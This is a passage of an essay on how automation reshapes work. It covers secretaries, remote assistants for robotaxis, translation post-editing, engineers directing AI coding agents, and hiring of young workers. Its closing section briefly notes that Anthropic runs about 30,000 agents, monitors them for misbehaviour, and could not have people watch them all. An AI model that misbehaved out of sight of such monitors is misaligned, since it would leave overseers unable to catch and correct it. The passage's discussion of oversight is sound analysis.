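| At the start | 60% | 20% | 52% |
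| Later, if only the titles changed | 60% | 50% | 52% |
| Later, if the work changed too | 60% | 20% | 28% |

If the company only gave 60 secretaries a new title, they still type as much as before and raise the average for assistants to 50%. A researcher who measured duties only at the start, and then counted titles, would report a fall from 52% to 28% in both cases. The researcher would have to measure the duties again to tell the cases apart. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) did this for American jobs between 2005 and 2015, separating changes in what people did within each occupation from changes in how many people worked in it.

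Official categories hide some of the relabelling and exaggerate some of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts secretaries and administrative assistants together, so swapping one title for the other does not change the total. In 2023 it counted 1,785,430 of them, about 1.1% of the workforce, excluding specialised groups such as legal and medical secretaries. The 18% figure for 1984 included all kinds of clerks, so the drop of more than 90% between the two shares overstates the decline in secretaries.

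Manthorpe argues that many administrative jobs survive under names such as human resources, compliance and business operations. Some of this is probably relabelling, since companies always had people who kept staff records. But a compliance officer who interprets regulations does different work from a typist. Employment totals also cannot show whether typists got the new jobs. Manthorpe's mother left secretarial work and did well in sales at a company that leased computers, but her case may not be typical.

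### Pay in automated offices

Secretaries' pay could have risen or fallen, depending on which parts of the work disappeared. Manthorpe describes research by Autor and Neil Thompson on two other office jobs that computers affected about equally between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine tasks such as data entry and kept the problems that needed judgement. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose while employment fell. Inventory clerks lost tasks that needed more expertise, such as working out prices, and kept mostly physical work that more people could do, so their wages fell.

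Secretaries fit neither pattern neatly. The job became easier to enter when it stopped requiring shorthand and fast typing, which took training, but coordinating a team took judgement and made the job harder to enter.

Dillender and Forsythe compared local labour markets in which employers adopted office technology at different rates. In markets with more adoption, office support jobs declined and college graduates in those jobs earned more. Total employment also rose, but the gains went mainly to college-educated women, so a secretary with only a high school diploma could lose her job even as local employment grew.

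## People who oversee driverless cars and machine translation

Few of the bank tellers and secretaries who kept their jobs ended up supervising a machine, but AI has already created jobs close to that in driving and translation. Remote assistants answer requests for help from driverless cars, and post-editors correct machine translations. Remote assistance employs very few people for the amount of driving it supports. Post-editing employs more of the old workforce of translators, usually at a lower rate per word than they earned for translating.

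### Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants

Companies test self-driving cars with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car makes a mistake. Each car needs its own safety driver, whose job is mostly the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people did badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

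A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from somewhere else, using video from the car. Each moving car needs its own remote driver, and a delay in the video can cause a crash. A remote assistant only gives the car information or advice. The car's software keeps control, and the assistant can turn to another car within seconds.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they used such workers. Their replies, published with Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describe the job. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, says it has never used remote drivers. Its staff have a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February they had used it only in training.

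### One request for help

When a badly parked truck blocks a Waymo car's lane, the car's software can request help. The system assigns the request to an available human assistant who has passed a test for that type of request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras and might draw a path around the truck. The software checks the path against the sensor data and can reject it or wait. In one case that Waymo filmed, the car let a cyclist pass before taking the suggested route.

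The exchange takes seconds, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. According to Waymo's reply, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before the assistant answers. The assistant then returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car. Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. A senior group in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

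Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so most of them handle exceptions and are not supervisors in Sheridan's sense. Staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, do monitor the fleet, but they too give guidance only when a car requests it.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on the replies by Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this. A Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, because a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel each way, compared with 150 from its American centres. That objection is weaker, because the research behind it concerns remote driving, and a tenth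 of a second matters much less to someone who is answering a question.

### How many cars for each person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant.

This counts every vehicle, including those parked or charging. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. If the cars averaged 15 mph, including stops, about 1,590 would be on the road at any moment, or 23 for each assistant on duty. Keeping 70 assistants on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

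| Measure | Vehicles per assistant |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet, assistants on duty | 43 |
| Moving cars at 15 mph, assistants on duty | 23 |
| Whole fleet, estimated assistants employed | 10 |

At the same speed, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours a week to cover those 4 million miles, which is full-time work for about 6,700 people. Remote assistance therefore replaces about 4% of the driving labour. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines.

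Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars shows that nobody is secretly driving them all, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars need advice, because each request takes so little time. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio as proof that the cars handle nearly everything without help. If an agent spent 30 seconds on each request, 70 agents with no idle time could answer 8,400 an hour while the fleet drove about 24,000 miles, which is enough for a request every three miles. The true rate may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose theirs to Markey.

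Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that it expects staffing to change accordingly. Motional, which also develops robotaxis, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This shows that engineers can nearly eliminate a category of exceptions, but these percentages don't measure how far the total number of interactions has fallen. Motional also uses plans that its assistants have reviewed as training data to reduce the need for assistance, so the assistants help to remove some of their own future work.

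Growth in the fleet, however, increases the amount of remote work, as in the staffing formula for the telephone exchange. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles by November (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each vehicle drove as far as before, requests per mile would have had to fall by a third to keep the amount of remote work constant.

An average also doesn't show how much work arrives at the busiest moments. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco while hundreds of Waymo cars were in the affected area. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked a person for confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. If 800 cars each send a request at once and each takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants need almost six minutes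 to answer them all. A company has to employ enough people for such days or accept that its cars will sometimes block the road.

### The assistants and the depot workers

The requirements vary between companies, but none of these employers demands a professional driving licence.

| Company | Where assistants work | Experience | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Driving licence, five years' clean record | About 9 hours |
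| Tesla | Texas, California | US licence for three years, ride-hailing or similar work preferred | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | US licence, five years' driving history | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US licence, remote operations work, related degree preferred | 7 hours 45 minutes |

Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and its staff in the Philippines need upper-intermediate English. Motional's training takes about 60 days, compared with three weeks for a telephone operator in a large city a century ago. Waymo measures its assistants by accuracy and handling time, much as telephone companies did. Markey did not ask about pay, and the companies did not state wages in their replies. Aurora mentions only that its assistants can earn a bonus and company shares.

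Some assistants are former drivers. Aurora has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, for the job, and Tesla looks for people with ride-hailing experience. But there are so few positions that even a company that hired only former drivers could employ only a small fraction of the people whose work its cars might replace.

More people work in depots and on the road than in remote assistance. Waymo lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, facilities managers and the drivers who test its technology, and says its operations bring hundreds of jobs to the cities it serves. Motional sends field staff when nobody can free a car remotely. Much of this work needs little knowledge of driving. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), an interview in an outlet openly hostile to Waymo, a contractor at the company's San Francisco depots describes cleaning human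 faeces out of the cars. Taxi drivers once did this cleaning themselves and also checked that passengers had got out and shut the doors.

Ride-hailing drivers may lose income before they lose their jobs. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo's cars are lowering its members' pay. The union has an interest in the claim, and pay could also fall because more drivers joined the apps or fares changed. But most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so a loss of work would show up as fewer trips and lower earnings long before anyone could count it as a layoff.

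### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions into construction zones (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

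Both incidents involved temporary arrangements that people had made on the spot. These are common on roads but too varied to map. A remote assistant can help only if the car sends a request, and software that does not recognise a closure is unlikely to send one. On Interstate 280, a state employee dealt with the exception: a patrol officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

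Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Each specialist is again supervising only one car, at least until the DMV is satisfied that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Safety drivers are so still useful whenever a company enters a new setting or has to prove itself again in an old one. But the company needs them only for its test fleet and aims to do without them.

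### Rules that require a person

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance of driverless cars. Senator Markey called for federal oversight in March 2026 (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). California requires companies testing cars without a driver to maintain a communication link with remote operators and train those operators. Zoox also follows training and reporting requirements under a federal exemption for its unusual vehicles.

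Since 2021, German law has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a person who can switch off the automated system or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because regulators worried about taxi drivers' jobs, but they have since loosened the rule.

A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles protects far more jobs than a requirement to have someone available. At one operator for every three vehicles, Waymo's February fleet would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. But those jobs, like the fireman's on a diesel locomotive, would depend on a rule that gets more expensive as the machine improves. The strongest argument for a second pilot in the cockpit also doesn't apply to driverless cars, because a car can usually pull over and wait for help.

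### From translating to post-editing

A translator reads a sentence in one language and writes it in another, while a post-editor compares a machine's translation with the original and decides whether to keep it, correct it or start again. The international standard for this work, ISO 18587 (2017), distinguishes light post-editing, which aims only for text that people can understand, from full post-editing, which should produce a result comparable to a human translation.

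The standard sets the same qualifications for full post-editing as for translation, such as a degree in translation or five years of full-time professional experience. The skill is different in practice, because modern systems produce fluent text even when the translation is wrong. An error such as a missing "not" is easier to overlook in a smooth sentence than in a clumsy one. The translator composes less and checks more, which is the kind of change that worried Bainbridge. Unlike a safety driver, a post-editor usually reads every sentence and finds something to correct often enough to stay in practice at checking.

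Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, for $250. At 6 cents a word, the translator has to post-edit about 4,170 words to earn the same amount. With good machine output, the translator may manage 5,000 words and earn $300. With poor output, the translator may manage only 3,500 and earn $210. The agency pays 40% less per word in either case, while the translator bears the risk that the output is bad. Some agencies instead pay according to how much the post-editor changes, but then the post-editor earns little for confirming that a sentence is correct, even though this takes time.

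*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Ali Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with language models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, they finished 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute, including quality bonuses. The experiment set the pay for each task in advance, so translators kept the benefit of working faster. Outside the experiment, an agency that knows the work has become quicker can lower the rate it pays. The gains were about four times as large for less skilled translators, which suggests that more people could compete for the same work.

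### Translators' employment and pay

The best-known employment study is *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using interest in Google Translate to measure each area's adoption of machine translation. For each extra percentage point that adoption rose, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that without machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs over the period. Demand for foreign language skills in other occupations also grew more slowly.

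The 28,000 are jobs that employers did not create, and most do not represent a worker who was dismissed. The loss is still large for an occupation with fewer than 80,000 jobs, including interpreters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study's main weakness is that areas where people search for Google Translate may differ from other areas in ways that also affect demand for translators. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of the much better systems that followed.

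Official figures are less alarming. The Bureau put median pay for interpreters and translators at $59,440 in May 2024 and expected employment to grow by 2% over the following decade. But the category combines people who translate text with people who interpret speech in hospitals and courts, so growth in interpreting could hide a fall in translation. A freelancer with half as much work may also still report the same occupation.

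Translators report larger changes. In a January 2024 survey of members of Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. Around the same time, the language-learning company Duolingo cut about 10% of its contractors, partly because of AI. An anonymous former contractor wrote on Reddit that two of the four people on one translation team had lost their jobs and that the other two would review AI output. This is only one person's account, but it describes some translators moving into supervising AI at the same time as others lost their jobs.

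Agencies argue that machine translation lets customers translate far more text, such as product listings and support pages that nobody would have paid a person to translate. They also say it frees translators for work where judgement matters. Both points are reasonable, but the extra text creates jobs only if someone checks it, and customers publish much of it unchecked.

### Routine, legal, medical and literary text

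People are most willing to use unchecked translations when they only need the general meaning, as with an email or a hotel review. In these cases readers run the machine themselves, so translation becomes self-service and involves no post-editing.

Legal translation still involves people partly because someone has to accept responsibility for the result. US immigration authorities, for example, require a translator to certify that the translation of a foreign-language document is complete and accurate, even if the translator used a machine to produce it.

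Translation errors in medicine can injure patients. A 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions by Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of cases, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Current systems are much better, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between common and less common languages is a reason to test each language separately. A 2024 US health department rule required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text.

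Literary translators have a different defence, since readers pay partly for the style, though this defence is weaker for popular fiction. In 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI translation, with human editing, on fewer than ten commercial novels. The trial excluded literary titles.

### Exceptions, errors and former workers

Post-editing has kept more of the old workforce because a post-editor normally reads the whole text, while a remote assistant sees only the cases that the car's software passes on. This also means that translators still have more work to lose. Agencies can already use software that estimates the quality of each translated sentence and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. If the software passes on only a fifth of the text, the work shrinks by up to 80% even if the translations get no better.

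The number of people who remain depends on more than how much harm an error can do. A driving mistake can kill someone, yet Waymo has one assistant on duty for every 43 vehicles, because the software handles immediate danger and an assistant could not react in time. A translation mistake usually does much less harm, but a person can check the text before anyone relies on it. Human checking is therefore most useful where an error would be serious and there is time to catch it, as in a contract or a patient's instructions.

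Post-editors mostly come from translation, because they need to know both languages and can recognise a bad translation from having written good ones. Remote assistants for driverless cars need to understand traffic, but ordinary motorists also understand it, and a company can hire assistants in another country. Taxi drivers therefore have little advantage in getting the new job. Translators do have an advantage in getting post-editing work, but it may not protect their pay, because they compete with all the other translators whose original work has become scarce.

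## Software engineers and office workers directing AI agents

A software engineer who works with an AI agent checks its output, as a post-editor does, and helps when it gets stuck, as a remote assistant does for a driverless car. The engineer also decides what the agent should build, so the role is closer to Sheridan's idea of a supervisor than most of the jobs AI has created in driving and translation are. So far, employers seem to be adding this work to existing jobs. They have also hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI.

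### One software task

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work toward a goal over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose what to do next, without waiting for a person to approve each step.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they press "pay" again on a slow page. The engineer first specifies that one order must never produce two charges, but that customers must still be able to deliberately buy the same thing twice. The engineer also decides that the agent may work on a test copy of the shop but not on the live payment system.

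The agent then searches the code, reproduces the fault, gives each order a unique number so that the system ignores repeated charges, and runs the shop's tests. If any fail, it revises the code and runs the tests again. The engineer may be directing two other agents, and interrupts this one only if it takes a wrong approach.

When the agent reports that it has finished, the engineer checks the work. The agent has tested a double click, but not a payment that goes through after the page has timed out. An engineer who has worked on payments knows to check for that case. The engineer then approves the release and is responsible if customers lose money.

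| Stage | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | States the result and the limits | Asks about gaps, suggests methods |
| Delegation | Grants access, interrupts if necessary | Finds the fault, writes and runs code |
| Checking | Looks for missing cases, reads the risky parts | Runs tests, reviews the changes |
| Acceptance | Approves the release | Prepares the release, watches for errors |

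Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session between October 2025 and April 2026, a person gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study leaves out the substantial share of use in which the agent runs without a conversation, so it probably overstates how closely people direct agents overall.

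Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. Novices in the subject had success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people at an intermediate level or above. An accountant who had never programmed in Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

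This suggests that a programmer has only a small advantage in directing a coding agent. But success meant achieving whatever the person set out to do, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to write than a payment system. An AI model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some people as more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

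### Code, research and speed at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses its Claude models to develop their successors. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's share-offering documents, says Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Claude's share of contributions had been in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to The State of AI, a commentary site.

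If both figures count code the same way, Claude's share is probably well above 90%. If it were only 90%, engineers would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024. Claude would have to write about 98% of the total for handwritten code to have stayed at its 2024 level.

Neither figure measures how useful the code is. A long program can do the same job as a short one, and engineers may later delete what an agent wrote. The multiple also depends on the date and the baseline. In an earlier Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself*, engineers were producing 8 times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. *The State of AI* also points out that a share of code is not a share of employees. A company can have AI write nearly all its code while employing more engineers than before.

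A second measure comes closer to describing people's jobs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. Claude "collaborated" on about 90% of the work, doing large parts of it under close human direction. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.

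The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure how long people spent specifying and checking the work that Claude led. If a researcher used to spend three days on a task and now spends a day checking what Claude did in an hour, Claude led the task, but the researcher still spent a third of the original time on it.

Research has sped up far less than code output has grown. In August, Anthropic did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, then examined the company's data for 11 weeks. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

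Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

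A large increase in code can produce a small increase in speed because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. If coding took half the time and became 45 times faster, the job as a whole would become 1.96 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because people would still need the other half of their time for deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and judging the results. These values are only an illustration, since writing 45 times as much code is not the same as writing it 45 times faster.

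### Agents at other companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change among the company's researchers. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked less in total than people. Each person therefore supervised about three agents on average, but use was very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

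People still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a very small share of the text its agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who plans, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

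Both companies have early access to the best models, employees who understand them, and a reason to show that the models work. Adoption elsewhere is more mixed. In a survey of businesses for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% used coding agents for production code and 42% trusted them to lead development work with human oversight. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

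In November the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its index, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, interviewed small business owners and found that they mainly used AI to build quick tools for their own operations, which did not make large numbers of jobs unnecessary. Neither source can represent the whole economy, but both suggest that an engineer at Anthropic is a poor guide to the average office worker in 2026.

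### Supervisory tasks in existing jobs

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study, looked at more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, they increasingly asked professional and technical workers to oversee and analyse a process instead of carrying it out by hand. The study calls this supervisory control, Sheridan's term, and compares it with the work of pilots, manufacturing technicians and utility operators.

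The companies were using AI to solve three kinds of problem. In a "bottleneck" problem, simple tasks pile up and keep a worker from more valuable ones, so AI speeds up the simple tasks. In a "cafeteria" problem, a worker has to consult experts from several fields and combine their advice, so AI predicts what each expert might have said from their past work. In a "learning curve" problem, a novice needs extra time for a complex task, so AI helps them work like a more experienced person.

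The results are much harder to check in some of these uses than in others. Someone who used to do the simple tasks in a bottleneck can recognise a mistake in them. A product manager who reads a prediction of what the company's lawyer would have said may not notice that it is wrong, and a novice has even less to compare the output with. The same difficulty appears in Anthropic's coding sessions, where novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

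*Humans in the Loop* also warns that supervisory jobs vary widely in quality. Nuclear plant operators are well paid and have interesting work, while people who watch automated factory equipment often earn less, and their jobs are harder to fill. Some AI tools leave people with tedious reviewing, while others require them to interpret information and solve problems. The kind of work people get depends partly on their employer, since the companies varied considerably in how they used the technology.

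A sample of about twenty companies can show that this change is happening but not how common it is. The study also describes early experiments, and Unterberger noted of factories that new equipment tends to need the most skilled attention while people are still getting it to work.

The tasks that disappear also differ between occupations. Anthropic analyzed which tasks people already give to Claude and calculated what would be left if each occupation lost them. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payments, so their work would require less skill. Property managers' work would require more skill, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Inventory clerks and accounting clerks differed in a similar way after computers arrived. The calculation covers only tasks, however, and employers may divide the remaining work differently.

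### A new duty without a new title

In *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, a January essay for Time, the economist Brynjolfsson (2026) divides work into asking the right question, carrying out the steps and evaluating the result. Brynjolfsson expects AI to take over the middle part and many workers to become "Chief Question Officers".

There is little sign that employers are hiring many people under this title or any similar one. Reliable counts of job adverts for directing AI agents are hard to find, and official statistics can take decades to include a new title, as they did with airplane designer.

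The better evidence suggests that employers are adding the duty of directing AI agents to existing jobs. The MIT study found supervisory tasks among workers already in professional and technical jobs. OpenAI's researchers direct agents and are still researchers. Among Claude Code users outside software, the fastest-growing groups were in management, sales and law.

A count of job titles would miss people who direct AI agents but have kept their old titles. With secretaries, employers sometimes did the opposite, introducing a new title for work that had changed only partly. To measure how common directing agents has become, researchers would need to compare the duties listed in job adverts over several years. But adverts have become a less reliable sign of hiring, because AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

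If directing agents remains part of other jobs, the people who do it may be more secure than they would be in a separate occupation. An elevator operator had nothing else to do once the car ran itself, while a property manager whose agents no longer need direction still has contracts to negotiate. But the new duty would then create few openings for people who don't already have one of these jobs.

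### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on who gets these jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The study followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same group of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

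Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

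The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers lost or left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The switch to dial, by contrast, hurt existing operators more than the young women who came after them. Growth in less exposed occupations has offset most of the recent loss for young Americans, but their total employment in the sample still fell by 1.9%.

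Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell more in occupations where people handed tasks over. Where people mostly worked with AI, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason a general slowdown in hiring would produce it.

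### Other explanations for the gap

Several economists doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the difference between exposed and other occupations predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

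The August 2026 version of their study tests such explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed, in percentage points, in the most exposed quintile compared with the least exposed. The first column uses firms with records since 2018, and the second uses the larger group with records since 2021. Parentheses again mark estimates not clearly different from zero.

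| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | (−9.1) | (−5.9) |
| All three | (−8.0) | (−5.1) |

Adjusting for interest rates and working from home makes little difference to the gap, but adjusting for education reduces it by half or more. If something other than AI has hurt demand for graduates, the first row overstates AI's effect. But AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The study found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the view that the adjustment removes too much.

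The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. It follows only firms that existed throughout the period, so an engineer who joined a newly founded company would not appear in it. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find little effect. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that using chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Most companies did not yet have agents that could complete long tasks. The Danish finding is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, so a large fall in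 their employment hardly changes total employment.

Figures for software hiring are harder to interpret. Adverts for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising in early 2026, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. But the total would also rise if employers advertised for ten more experienced engineers and five fewer beginners, which would make the occupation harder to enter. The gap for young workers extends beyond software, since it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and technology firms.

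### Where the next supervisors will learn

Beginners traditionally learned software engineering by fixing small faults and writing simple features, with an experienced engineer correcting their work. Small fixes and simple features are also the tasks that companies can most easily give to agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and complements knowledge they gain through practice. If so, experienced workers gain from AI, while beginners lose the paid work that would have given them experience.

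A hypothetical example shows why this can happen even if every employer wants more experienced engineers. A company pays a junior engineer $80,000 a year and uses $15,000 of a senior engineer's time to train them. The junior produces work worth $75,000, so training costs the company $20,000 a year. If agents can then do the same work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only $5,000 and training costs $90,000 a year. The company recovers this money only if the engineer stays, and a competitor can avoid the cost by hiring the engineer after the training.

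A shortage of experienced people would take years to appear. If senior engineers work for 30 years after their training, about 3.3% retire annually. If companies trained only half as many replacements, the number of senior engineers would shrink by 1.7% of its original size each year. Employers could cut junior hiring for most of a decade before the loss became obvious, and then need several years to reverse it.

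The people companies still hire may also learn less from one another. OpenAI reports that agents are good at fixing problems with its research equipment, and that fewer researchers now ask for help on an internal channel. One team has stopped holding help sessions for colleagues. This saves everyone time, but newcomers lose conversations in which they might have learned how an experienced colleague finds a fault. Beginners may also get less practice finding faults themselves. The share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about six months.

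Agents could also help beginners learn. A junior engineer can ask one to explain an unfamiliar program at any hour, or attempt a complete project that employers once gave only to experienced engineers. In Anthropic's study, most of the difference in success between levels of expertise was between novices and intermediate users, so people may not need a decade of practice to direct an agent reasonably well. For coding tasks, they could gain that expertise in accounting or law instead of programming, as long as those fields still train beginners.

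Whether any of this works depends on what employers ask beginners to do. Engineers practise the judgement that supervision requires when they predict what an agent's code will do, test it and explain its failures, rather than accepting it because it passed its tests. *Humans in the Loop* recommends that companies design jobs for learning and promotion, and provide training that builds judgement as well as knowledge of the field. But those measures cost money, and employees can still leave once trained.

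### AI as the reviewer

Engineers who no longer write code could review it instead, but they cannot read everything that agents produce. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. At Anthropic's rate of growth, that becomes 4,500 lines. An engineer who can carefully check 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to read one day's output. The engineer therefore has to read quickly, read only part of the code or give some of the reviewing to AI.

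Companies already do the last of these. In a passage that the blogger skybrian quotes, Anthropic says Claude found mistakes that the company's engineers had missed, and it calls those engineers among the best in the world at building such systems. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to Huamani, and it uses monitoring systems to detect when they misbehave. Watching that many agents continuously would take far more people than Anthropic could practically employ.

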